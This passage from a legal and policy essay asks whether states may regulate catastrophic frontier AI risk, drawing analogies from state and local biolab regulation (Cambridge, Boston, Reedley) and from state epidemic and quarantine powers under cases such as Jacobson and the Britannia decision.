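For most purposes, the remaining claim is that federal control would be wiser. That claim is serious, and the failure of the constitutional argument does not weaken it. Frazier wants Congress to "take up the regulatory tasks with nationwide consequences", not to leave frontier AI unregulated. Federal officials may also know more about some of the threats than state officials do.

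*Hillsborough* contains a good argument for giving a federal agency power over state AI rules. The Court left the county's ordinances in place partly because the FDA was watching the plasma supply and could preempt local rules "with relative ease" if they threatened it. No federal agency has that power over state frontier AI laws. If such a law seriously damaged AI development nationwide, it would stay in force until the state repealed it, a court struck it down on other grounds, or Congress passed a law overriding it.

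The Just Security commentary objects that the White House offered little in return for the state laws it wanted to eliminate. The White House's March framework would impose duties on developers only for child safety, and it does not provide for evaluating frontier models before release. The objection is strong against that framework but much weaker against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state audits and incident reports with federal ones.

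Just Security also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate developing a model from deploying it, as both Frazier and the White House want to do. One of its examples is a law that makes developers report their safety testing without requiring them to test. Such a law might count as regulating development, because the testing happens before release, or as a disclosure rule of the kind Frazier would leave to the states. SB 53's transparency report is similar, since developers publish it with the finished model but it largely covers work done during development.

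## State and local regulation of biological laboratories

A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens could cause the kind of outbreak that California, New York and Illinois want AI developers to guard against. Federal law covers some laboratories closely and others barely at all, and a few states and cities have had their own rules since the 1970s. If only the federal government could regulate biological catastrophes, states would have no authority to license such laboratories.

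### The federal rules and what they miss

The strictest federal rules apply to select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list that includes the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Congress called for these rules in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The CDC's December 2002 rule also requires safety, security and emergency plans, staff training, records and inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR Part 73* (2014) covers state and local agencies, so a state public health laboratory that has select agents must register too.

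Genetic engineering has separate federal rules, the NIH Guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health first issued in 1976. Institutions that follow them must set up a biosafety committee, assess the risk of each experiment and contain it accordingly. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering research must follow the Guidelines in all such work, including projects it pays for itself. The main penalty is loss of funding, so a company that takes no federal money can generally ignore them.

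The CDC and NIH also publish a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which describes four biosafety levels. It recommends level 3 (BSL-3) for most work with the tuberculosis bacterium and level 4 (BSL-4), where people wear pressurized suits or handle samples in sealed cabinets, for work with Ebola. The manual is only advice unless a regulation, grant or permit makes it binding.

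These rules mostly do not cover privately funded laboratories that work with pathogens outside the select agent list, such as HIV, tuberculosis and dengue. Such laboratories need a permit to import pathogens and must obey workplace safety law, but no federal biosafety agency has to inspect them or even know that they exist. When Boston was drafting its own rules in 2006, Miller's *Boston to regulate research* noted that federal rules on select agents were mandatory but that there were none on biosafety in general.

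The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has criticized this arrangement for years. In 2009 it found that no federal agency knew how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories the country had or was responsible for finding out. In January 2023 it reported that the United States does not oversee privately funded research on potential pandemic pathogens, even research that makes them more dangerous, unless the pathogens are select agents.

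### How Cambridge came to regulate genetic engineering

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments. In 1976 Harvard was planning a special facility for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about the danger, and a local weekly published an exposé. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council held two hearings before overflow crowds, then voted 5 to 4 on July 7 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that NIH placed in its two highest containment classes. The council also set up a review board to study the question.

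The board, a panel of citizens, heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council wrote almost all of the board's recommendations into law the next month. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the research's best-known opponent, voted in favor.

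The ordinance passed by the City of Cambridge (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies that NIH had no authority over. It also added local duties, such as requiring institutions to prepare a manual of all their procedures for the research. In 1981 the council extended the regulations as biotechnology companies were arriving. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councilor Sandra Graham's argument that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves".

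Cambridge still has a biosafety committee, and its code still borrows from the federal guidelines. The city can use federal expertise this way without giving up its authority. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), the health commissioner decides whether to accept federal changes to key definitions, and a change takes effect if the commissioner does nothing for sixty days.

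In a fifty-year retrospective, Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with leading to the biotech boom in Kendall Square. That is hard to prove, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the regulations clearly did not drive the industry away.

Many scientists worried that other cities would follow Cambridge and each write different rules. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and preemption was one of the main disputes. Representative Paul Rogers's bill would have displaced most local rules, while Senator Edward Kennedy's would have let states and cities be stricter than the federal government. None of the bills became law, and the Cambridge ordinance stayed in force. The dispute closely resembled the present one over AI, except that both sides in 1977 assumed local rules would stand unless Congress displaced them.

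### New York, Maryland and Florida

A law New York passed in 1978 gives the state health department power to regulate recombinant DNA research and to certify the institutions that do it, whether or not they take federal money. The law makes guidance that NIH enforces through grants a legal duty for private laboratories in the state.

Maryland, which has an unusually large number of laboratories working on dangerous pathogens, created a registry of biological agents in 2002. People who hold the listed agents must report them to the state health department, which keeps the information largely confidential. The state list overlaps heavily with the federal one, so the registry does little about unlisted pathogens. But Maryland officials responding to a fire or a theft can use it to find out what is in the building without depending on a federal agency.

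Florida went further in 2023 and banned research that is reasonably likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that someone has made more transmissible or more deadly. Such work is one kind of gain-of-function research, which includes any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The state health department can ask a court to stop a violation, and researchers who apply for state or local funding must disclose whether their work would fall under the ban.

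The Florida law is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the line Frazier would draw for AI, under which states may regulate only how people use a dangerous technology. It bans creating the dangerous thing itself, and the harm it is meant to prevent would spread far beyond Florida. But the law is recent and apparently untested in court, so it is better evidence of what state legislatures think they may do than of what judges will allow.

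### Boston's laboratory permits

Boston has the most detailed local system. The city passed its first ordinance in 1981 and added a recombinant DNA regulation in 1994. In 2004, three Boston University researchers caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, from their work. In 2006, the Boston Public Health Commission adopted broader rules, which it amended in 2019.

A laboratory needs a permit if it operates at BSL-3 or above, or if it uses recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*. The process works roughly as follows:

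1. The institution sets up a biosafety committee that reports to a senior official. At least two members must come from the community and have no connection to the institution.
2. It applies to the commission, whose staff review the application.
3. For a BSL-4 laboratory, the Boston Biosafety Committee, an advisory group that includes six city residents, reviews the permit and the proposed projects. City officials inspect the space, and the CDC carries out its own review.
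4. Once it has a permit, the institution must renew it every year, report on its biosafety committee and hold an annual public meeting.

*Appendix O*, Boston University's guide to the city's requirements, adds that laboratories must follow the highest safety standards in both the NIH Guidelines and the federal biosafety manual. So a Boston laboratory can lose its permit for ignoring advice that a similar laboratory elsewhere could legally ignore.

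The city's only BSL-4 laboratory is in Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, built largely with federal money as part of the national biodefense program. The building was finished in 2008. Lawsuits and environmental reviews caused much of the delay that followed, but BSL-4 work also required the city's approval, which the commission gave in December 2017.

As conditions of the permit, the Boston Public Health Commission required a plan for isolating anyone exposed to a pathogen, proof of staff training, and approval of the procedures for using certain sealed cabinets. The university must also notify the commission and the city council at least thirty days before it starts a new BSL-4 project. Until 2019 the city banned recombinant DNA research on BSL-4 pathogens, even though the federal government had paid to build the laboratory for studying such pathogens.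 Muchohi (2019), then the commission's director of biological safety, told laboratories that the new rules would replace the ban with a rigorous approval process.

In 2022 Boston's rules applied to research that NIH had not reviewed. Boston University scientists had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. When the work drew public attention, an NIH official said the agency should have heard about it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need to ask the agency. But the city commission had approved the research, though its approval did not settle the argument about whether the experiment was wise.

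### What federal law says about state laboratory rules

Congress has expressly preserved state law for clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 let states regulate the same matters as long as their rules are not inconsistent with federal ones. If a state's requirements are at least as strict, the federal government can exempt laboratories there from the federal program. New York and Washington have obtained this exemption, so the state is the main regulator for many of their laboratories.

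Worker safety rules are different because federal law can preempt them. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety law preempted Illinois licensing rules for people who handle hazardous waste, because a federal standard covered the same issue and Illinois had no federally approved plan. The federal statute leaves states free to act where no federal standard exists. Federal regulators have a standard for blood-borne pathogens but no general one for laboratory biosafety, so Boston and Cambridge have considerable room to regulate it. A local rule that duplicated the blood-borne standard mainly to protect workers would be more vulnerable to preemption.

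The select agent statute neither preserves nor expressly displaces state law. Federal agencies commonly state in preambles to the implementing rules that these preempt inconsistent state and local laws, which is ordinary conflict preemption. Congress also assumed that states would act in an emergency, since the statute requires the federal government to take steps to notify state and local health authorities if a select agent escapes and threatens the public. Nothing in the statute suggests that Congress wanted to occupy the whole field of laboratory safety, and under *Hillsborough*, the detail of the federal rules would not be enough to prove that it did.

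### Reedley

The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, a farming town of about 26,000 people, is a good test of how these powers work in practice. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly been vacant for years. The hose violated the building code, so she showed her badge and went in. She found laboratory equipment, about a thousand mice, and freezers full of vials, some of them labeled with the names of diseases.

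The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a bipartisan report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Harper told the county and the FBI about the laboratory. About two months later, the FBI told her that it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property.

The city then used ordinary state and local powers. Officials entered with an inspection warrant on March 16, 2023, and found thousands of vials, many unlabeled or marked in a code. They established that the companies running the site had no laboratory license, had not registered with the state as producers of medical waste and were not using a licensed hauler. County health inspectors came in April and state inspectors in early May. A court order allowed the city to have the mice put down, and further orders allowed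 officials to destroy the biological material as a public nuisance. By August they had removed about 104 tons of general waste and 448 gallons of medical and biological waste.

The CDC arrived on May 2, after months of requests from local officials and a call from their congressman, Jim Costa. Relying on labels, it listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. It declined to test any of the material, even after local officials offered to pay. In an email, CDC staff explained that most of the material they could identify was outside their authority because it was not on the select agent list.

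A CDC official later told Reedley's city manager that the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. The House Select Committee on the CCP argued persuasively that this was wrong, because such a rule would let a terrorist avoid testing by peeling off a label, and because the CDC had tested unlabeled powder during the anthrax attacks. The committee's report relies heavily on local officials' memories of their calls with the CDC, although emails support the central point about testing.

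The most alarming claim is unproven and can no longer be tested. Local officials and contractors reported finding a freezer labeled "Ebola" while clearing the building in July, but they had no photograph, and they destroyed the contents before the CDC replied to their email. A sample of Ebola would have brought the laboratory under the select agent rules.

The federal government did have power over the business that the laboratory supported, because its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen, was selling test kits, which the FDA regulates. After a two-week trial in May 2026, a jury convicted Zhu of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the agency. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported that none of the convictions concerned the pathogens. Zhu asked for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for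 Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gave December 14 as the new sentencing date.

The state also handled the final cleanup. On November 9, 2026, almost four years after Harper saw the hose, state health officials began removing the last materials with a state court's permission, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

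The Reedley case therefore supports the claim that states have the power to act. City and state officials entered the laboratory, inspected a possible biological hazard and destroyed it, and the CDC worked alongside them without objecting that the subject was federal. The case is much weaker evidence that states regulate laboratories well. California had no system that would have detected the laboratory, which was found only because an officer noticed a hose and knocked on the door. The operators had already run a similar laboratory in Fresno.

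### The Las Vegas house

A related discovery in 2026 exposed the same weakness in Nevada. After a tip, Las Vegas police searched a house linked to Zhu on January 31, using a robot to clear it and taking air samples, according to the Associated Press' *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found* (2026). They found refrigerators with vials of unknown liquid. Zhu's lawyer said that Zhu, in custody since his arrest in October 2023, was not involved in any laboratory there.

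The FBI gave more technical help than the CDC had given in Reedley. Its specialists recovered 1,266 samples and sent them to a federal laboratory, which tested 15 and found influenza A and B. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reported that most of the items were consistent with parts for diagnostic kits and that genetic sequencing found no new or engineered flu strains. The evidence points more to leftover materials from a test-kit business than to a working laboratory.

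*Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), from the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center, where Las Vegas police work with state and federal agencies, lists among its lessons a lack of legislation or clear authority to regulate or investigate such laboratories. Las Vegas police asked for the samples back, stored them at the region's public health laboratory and planned more testing. Prosecutors had to use laws written for other purposes. Federal gun charges against the property manager were unrelated to biosafety, and a court dismissed them. A county charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste remained, according to KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*.

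Congress could close this gap nationwide, but it has moved slowly. Rep. Jim Costa and colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 5747, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, in 2025. In February 2026, more than three years after Harper's discovery, Costa's office was still asking House leaders to give the bill a hearing (Office of Rep. Jim Costa, 2026).

### The May 2025 order and gene synthesis

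On May 5, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order intended to tighten federal rules on the safety of biological research. He paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials could write a new policy. He also directed them to develop a strategy for such research conducted without federal funding, and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. In doing so, he acknowledged the gap GAO had described, since he would not have needed legislative proposals if he already had full control over private laboratories.

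The order also made the rules uncertain for gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA and similar molecules to a customer's design. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Benchtop machines let customers make the material themselves. The 2024 federal screening framework required researchers spending federal life sciences grants to buy only from suppliers that followed it, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains. The framework did not bind suppliers whose customers spent private money.

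Trump's order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. A 2026 analysis for the California Legislature found that it was unclear whether the 2024 version still applied. The order had not expressly rescinded that version, but Pennsylvania State University was telling its researchers that the framework was on hold. The Counterfactual's *S.3741 and the Art of Not Dying*, a 2026 blog post, reported that the government had issued no replacement.

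California legislators responded with AB 1864, which would prohibit suppliers from making or selling covered products in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework. Violators would face a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). That penalty seems too small to worry a large company, though losing access to California customers might. The bill would also let the state health department adopt its own equivalent rules. It was still in Senate committees in June 2026. Existing California law is narrower, requiring the California State University system, and asking the University of California, to develop guidance on buying from suppliers that try to prevent misuse.

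New York's bill, A3283, would have the state health department write the rules and require suppliers to identify dangerous sequences and keep records. It passed the Assembly on March 23, 2026, but LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03283* (2025) lists no Senate vote after that. The two bills suggest that legislators in both states see preventing biological attacks as part of their job, even when the product comes from another state. Neither bill is yet evidence that a state has successfully regulated gene synthesis companies.

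The case for a national rule is stronger for DNA synthesis than for laboratory buildings. DNA travels by mail, and a buyer who fails one state's checks can order from a supplier that serves a laxer state. Hopkins (2026) finds in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that industry supports a legal requirement to screen and that concern about national security has brought the parties together. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening for all US customers, with audits and adversarial tests.

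### How much a thin precedent proves

Defenders of federal control can fairly object that few states regulate research laboratories closely. Most have no general license for them. The most developed local systems are in the neighboring cities of Cambridge and Boston, and both take much of their technical content from federal documents. Maryland's registry mostly covers agents that the federal government already tracks. These examples do not show a strong national tradition of state biosafety regulation.

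But how many states regulate laboratories matters little to the constitutional question. A state doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused, and exclusive federal authority would make the Boston permit invalid even if Boston were the only city that issued one. Congress debated displacing local rules in 1977 but didn't. It later wrote the select agent law without a preemption clause, when Cambridge and Boston were already regulating laboratories. This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Constitution bars states from regulating biological risk.

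The small number of laws matters more under the *Garamendi* footnote, where a court might ask whether a state is acting within its traditional competence. Fifty years of rules in a handful of places would modestly support a state's claim that it is. A state could make a better case by pointing to the general health powers that Reedley's officials used, which all states have and which are much older than genetic engineering.

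## State powers in epidemics

Congress left the 1793 yellow fever epidemic in Philadelphia to Pennsylvania and the city, which is evidence against Frazier's assertion that contagion was a matter for the national government from the start. The epidemic killed about 5,000 people in what was then the national capital, and President Washington and most federal officials left town. Congress responded the next year with a law that let the president convene it somewhere else during an epidemic.

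In 1796 the House debated a bill that would have let the president decide where ships should wait in quarantine and for how long. Some members argued that this was part of regulating foreign commerce, a reasonable view, since quarantine stops ships. But the House removed that power from the bill, and the law that passed had federal officers help enforce the states' quarantine rules. Congress kept this arrangement in a second law in 1799. Many of those who voted on these laws had helped write or ratify the Constitution, and they evidently didn't think it had taken authority over epidemics away from the states.

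### Steamboats and quarantine

The Supreme Court first discussed state powers in epidemics in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). New York had granted a monopoly on steam navigation in its waters. Thomas Gibbons, who ran steamboats between New Jersey and New York under a federal license, challenged the monopoly and won because his license overrode it.

The monopoly's lawyers raised quarantine, citing the laws of 1796 and 1799 as proof that states could regulate interstate and foreign commerce. Chief Justice John Marshall disagreed, writing that states pass quarantine laws under their separate power over the health of their citizens. He listed "health laws of every description" among the subjects the states had never surrendered. Congress had no general power over these subjects, though it could control state health laws as far as regulating commerce required.

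Marshall's remarks on quarantine were not needed to decide the case, so they didn't bind later courts. They still weigh against the claim that control of contagion is exclusively federal, because Marshall left quarantine with the states even though he saw "great force" in the argument that only Congress may regulate interstate commerce.

### The *Britannia*

The Court settled the question in *Compagnie Francaise de Navigation a Vapeur v. Louisiana State Board of Health* (1902). In 1898 the French steamship *Britannia* arrived at New Orleans from Marseilles and Palermo with cargo and 408 passengers, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. Some were American citizens and others were immigrants planning to settle in the region. The ship's owner said all the immigrants were healthy. But New Orleans was under quarantine, and the state board of health had barred any group of people, sick or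 healthy, from entering a quarantined place, on the theory that newcomers would give the disease more people to infect.

The owner sued for damages, arguing that Louisiana was blocking foreign commerce, violating treaties with France and Italy, and contradicting federal immigration and quarantine laws. Opponents of state AI laws now make similar arguments. The Court rejected all of the owner's arguments. Justice Edward White wrote that state quarantine laws are valid until Congress displaces them, even when they affect interstate or foreign commerce. He did not read the treaties as giving up the power to protect public health. The federal quarantine act of 1893 required federal officials to cooperate with state health boards and to add their own rules where local ones were missing or too weak.

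Justice Henry Brown, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissented but accepted that states could quarantine infected or recently exposed people when Congress had not acted. He objected to excluding healthy people indefinitely, since the danger was "not to the population, but to the immigrants". He also thought the order violated the treaties.

Brown had good reason to be suspicious. Open Casebook's *Public Health* points to a history of prejudice against Italians in New Orleans, where a mob lynched eleven of them in 1891. A state's power over epidemics does not excuse discrimination. In 1900, San Francisco quarantined part of Chinatown against plague and enforced the order only against Chinese residents. A federal court struck the order down in *Jew Ho v. Williamson*.

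The *Britannia* decision also left Congress free to take over quarantine. White quoted an 1886 case, also from Louisiana, in which the Court had accepted that a national quarantine system would override inconsistent state laws. Over the following decades the states handed their port quarantine stations to the federal government, the last in 1921. Port quarantine is now federal in practice, but it became so through legislation and agreement, more than a century after the Constitution.

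### *Jacobson* and its limits

In February 1902, with smallpox spreading, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered everyone in the city to be vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in the past five years. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill. A court fined him five dollars.

The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Harlan, writing for the majority, held that the vaccination law was an exercise of the police power, which the state had kept when it joined the Union. He reasoned that "a community has the right to protect itself against an epidemic", and that legislators, not judges, should choose between competing medical theories.

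Harlan set several limits. A health law must have a real connection to public health, and officials may not apply it in an arbitrary or oppressive way. The law must also give way to conflicting federal law. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Court enforced constitutional rights during a pandemic by blocking New York's caps of 10 and 25 people at religious services.

Defenders of federal control could make more of another passage in *Jacobson*, where Harlan described the laws that states may clearly pass as ones about matters "completely within" their territory, which do not necessarily affect people in other states. A safety rule for an AI model sold nationwide does affect people elsewhere. But Harlan was describing the minimum that the police power covers, and three years earlier the Court had let Louisiana turn away a French ship. *Jacobson* is also weaker support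 for the states than its fame suggests, because the dispute was between a state and one of its own residents over personal liberty, and no federal law was involved.

### Who does what today

The main federal quarantine statute, section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 (42 U.S.C. § 264), lets federal health officials make rules to stop diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. They may detain people only for diseases that the president has listed in an executive order, including cholera, plague, smallpox, measles, Ebola and new kinds of influenza that could cause a pandemic. Officials can detain someone arriving from abroad. Inside the country, they can detain an infected person who is traveling between states or is likely to infect others who will do so.

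Federal officials rarely use their quarantine power. In January 2020, they quarantined 195 Americans who had been evacuated from Wuhan to a California air base, under the first such federal order in more than fifty years.

In 2002, Congress added a savings clause to the federal quarantine statute. Under the clause, federal quarantine law overrides a state or local rule only "to the extent that such a provision conflicts with an exercise of Federal authority". The clause came in the same act as the select agent rules, so Congress preserved state quarantine law even while it was responding to the threat of biological terrorism. The clause also applies to a federal power to detain infected people in wartime to protect troops and war workers, so Congress did not make even that subject exclusively federal.

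States hold most other powers over epidemics. They can isolate people who are sick, quarantine people who may have been exposed, and close schools and businesses. They also decide which vaccines children need for school and which diseases doctors and laboratories must report. These reports go to state or local health departments, which share data with the CDC largely by agreement, so the federal government depends on the states to know how far an outbreak has spread.

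In April 2020 President Trump claimed the power to end state lockdowns, saying that "when somebody's the president of the United States, the authority is total". Three days later he told governors that they would make their own decisions. By then about forty governors had issued stay-at-home orders, which the president had no legal power to cancel. *A database of US state policies to mitigate COVID-19* (Skinner, Flannery and colleagues, 2022) describes the states as the front line of the response, which they ran without unified federal guidance.

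Some states even restricted travelers from other states. In 2020 Hawaii and Maine made visitors quarantine for fourteen days, and federal courts refused to block either rule. The Justice Department backed the businesses suing Maine, arguing that the rule discriminated against people from out of state rather than that quarantine was a federal subject.

Ngov (2016) takes a less generous view of state power, arguing that federal law could preempt state quarantine rules, either by occupying the field or because the state rules obstruct federal aims, and that the usual presumption against preemption would not save them. The field-preemption argument is hard to reconcile with the savings clause, which limits preemption to conflicts. The obstruction argument is stronger. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, New Jersey confined Kaci Hickox, a nurse returning from Sierra Leone, in a tent outside a hospital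 for about three days although she had no symptoms. Federal officials worried that such treatment would discourage volunteers from going to West Africa, but they had issued only guidance. A binding federal rule letting healthy volunteers go home under monitoring would probably have overridden New Jersey's order.

### The eviction moratorium

During COVID-19 the CDC tested how far the 1944 statute reaches. In September 2020 it banned landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent, reasoning that evicted people would move and spread the virus. Landlords who broke the ban risked fines of up to $250,000 and up to a year in jail.

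The Supreme Court ended the federal eviction ban by a 6–3 vote in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The statute lets officials take "other measures" they judge necessary, but it gives examples such as fumigation, disinfection and destroying infected animals. The majority thought these all targeted disease directly, whereas an eviction might or might not lead to an infection in another state. It called the statute a "wafer-thin reed" for such a broad power. By then the ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The majority wanted clear permission from Congress for a measure of that size, especially one that intruded on landlord-tenant relations, which are mainly governed by state law.

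Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent has some force. He pointed out that the statute allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a ban on evictions does. Congress had also extended an earlier version of the ban for a month, in a law that referred to the same statute.

The decision was about what Congress had authorized, and the majority expressly left Congress free to authorize more. It therefore doesn't show that the Constitution reserves epidemics to the states. But it is strong evidence that a federal agency doesn't gain authority just because a danger is national, since the CDC still needed a statute when the virus was in every state.

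The Court took the same approach in January 2022. It blocked a federal rule requiring about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested weekly, because Congress had given the workplace safety agency power to regulate job hazards, not public health in general. The same day, it allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take Medicare and Medicaid money, because Congress had let the health secretary attach safety conditions to those payments.

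### Where Congress has displaced the states

Federal law overrides the states much more thoroughly on vaccines, tests and treatments. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, lets the health secretary declare that a disease is an emergency or that there is a credible risk it will become one. The declaration names products, called countermeasures in the act, and protects the people who make, distribute and administer them.

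The U.S. Code makes these people immune from suit under federal and state law for almost any loss connected with using the product, including death. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1*, this immunity seems to cover most state claims for negligence, malpractice and wrongful death. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Victims must bring such a case in one federal court, in Washington, and prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Congress set up a separate federal program to compensate for serious injuries and deaths.

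The act also expressly preempts some state law. While a declaration is in force, no state may apply to a covered product any legal requirement that relates to its design, development, testing, manufacture, sale or use and differs from the federal requirements. Courts may not review the secretary's decision to issue a declaration.

This clause changed who could give vaccines. Florida let pharmacists give only certain vaccines, and only to adults, while North Carolina generally required a prescription. In *Preemption of State and Local Requirements Under a PREP Act Declaration* (2021), Justice Department lawyers concluded that states could not enforce such limits to stop qualified pharmacists from giving COVID-19 tests and vaccines. They admitted that this was difficult to square with the act's wording, because the act preempts state rules that differ from a federal "requirement" and the secretary's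 declaration mostly gives permission. They decided that the conditions attached to the permission counted as requirements.

In December 2024 the federal health department extended the PREP Act's liability protections for certain COVID-19 activities through 2029, including for pharmacists who give COVID-19 and seasonal flu vaccines, according to ASHE's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*. But the act does not displace all state law about the pandemic. Federal appeals courts have sent many suits against nursing homes over COVID-19 deaths back to state courts.

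The PREP Act is a much better model than quarantine for people who want a single federal rule for AI. A vaccine, like an AI model, is designed once and used everywhere, and its maker could struggle to satisfy fifty sets of design rules. Congress decided that uniformity was worth taking away most injured people's right to sue, but it had to pass a statute to do so.

### What COVID-19 showed about performance

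The pandemic produced some evidence on the separate question of whether states should have so much responsibility. In *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (2023), Bollyky, Castro and colleagues compared the fifty states and Washington, DC, from January 2020 through July 2022. They adjusted death rates for age and underlying illness, then looked for associations with policies, behavior and social conditions.

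Hawaii had 147 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and Arizona had 581, compared with 372 nationally. States with less poverty, more education and more trust between people tended to do better. Mask and other mandates were associated with fewer infections, and higher vaccination rates with fewer deaths. The governor's party made no clear difference, but states where more people voted for Trump in 2020 tended to do worse.

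The study can't show that state control led to more deaths, even though far fewer people would have died nationwide at Hawaii's death rate. It is observational, so it can't prove that any policy caused the differences between states. Many of the factors it identified, such as poverty and trust, would still vary under a single national policy, and Hawaii is a group of islands that could quarantine arrivals. All the states had the same federal government at any given time, so comparing them can't show how a more centralized country would have done. The study does give a reason to think that state decisions mattered, so good state policies may have protected people whom bad ones did not.

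*Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (Holtz et al., 2020) provides better evidence for central coordination. It combines county-level data on stay-at-home orders with location data from more than 27 million mobile devices and the social connections of more than 220 million Facebook users. People moved around less when states that were nearby, or where they had many friends, told residents to stay home. When a third of these states had such orders, mobility fell about as much as it did from a state's own order.

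Each state's policy partly depended on what other states did. In a simple model the researchers built from their estimates, the harm from acting separately grew with the number of states that refused to cooperate. The finding about movement is more solid than the finding about harm, because the data cover only the first months of the pandemic and measure how much people moved, not how many got sick. The model also assumes that a coordinated policy is a well-chosen one, but a national government could coordinate the states around a bad policy. States could also coordinate by agreement, without the national government.

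Federal control of testing in early 2020 shows how much harm a central mistake can do. The CDC sent state laboratories a faulty test in February, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests. The FDA relaxed those rules only on February 29, after the virus had spread largely undetected for weeks. But the federal government also paid for the rapid development and purchase of vaccines, which no state could easily have done alone. States and pharmacies then administered the vaccines, so the country needed both levels of government, though both made serious errors.

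### States that gave up powers and states that joined forces

After 2020 many states cut back emergency powers. Weber and Barry-Jester (2021), in *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, counted at least 26 that had passed laws permanently weakening officials' authority to protect public health. Ohio's legislature overrode a veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Kentucky limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days, and Pennsylvania voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days, in both cases unless legislators extended them.

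Some of these limits are defensible, because an elected legislature should probably have a say in an emergency that lasts for months. But the limits also make a fast response harder, and an outbreak in a state with weak powers can spread to its neighbors, which is a drawback of leaving epidemics to the states. Even so, the legislatures were moving power around within their own governments or declining to use it, not giving it to the federal government.

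Other states moved in the opposite direction in 2025. In June, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal health secretary, dismissed all seventeen members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In September, California, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance, which Hawaii soon joined, and began issuing their own vaccine recommendations. New York, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and other northeastern states, along with New York City, announced a similar group, the Northeast Public Health Collaborative. In October, the governors of fourteen states and Guam set up a broader Governors Public Health Alliance to share data and prepare for emergencies.

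The split widened in January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from seventeen to eleven. Medical groups challenged the change in court, and the West Coast states continued to recommend the fuller schedule. The same month, after the United States left the World Health Organization, California joined the organization's network for detecting and responding to outbreaks. Joining is close to the limit of what a state may do, since states can't make treaties, but it doesn't amount to a treaty because the network is a technical partnership that also includes universities and laboratories.

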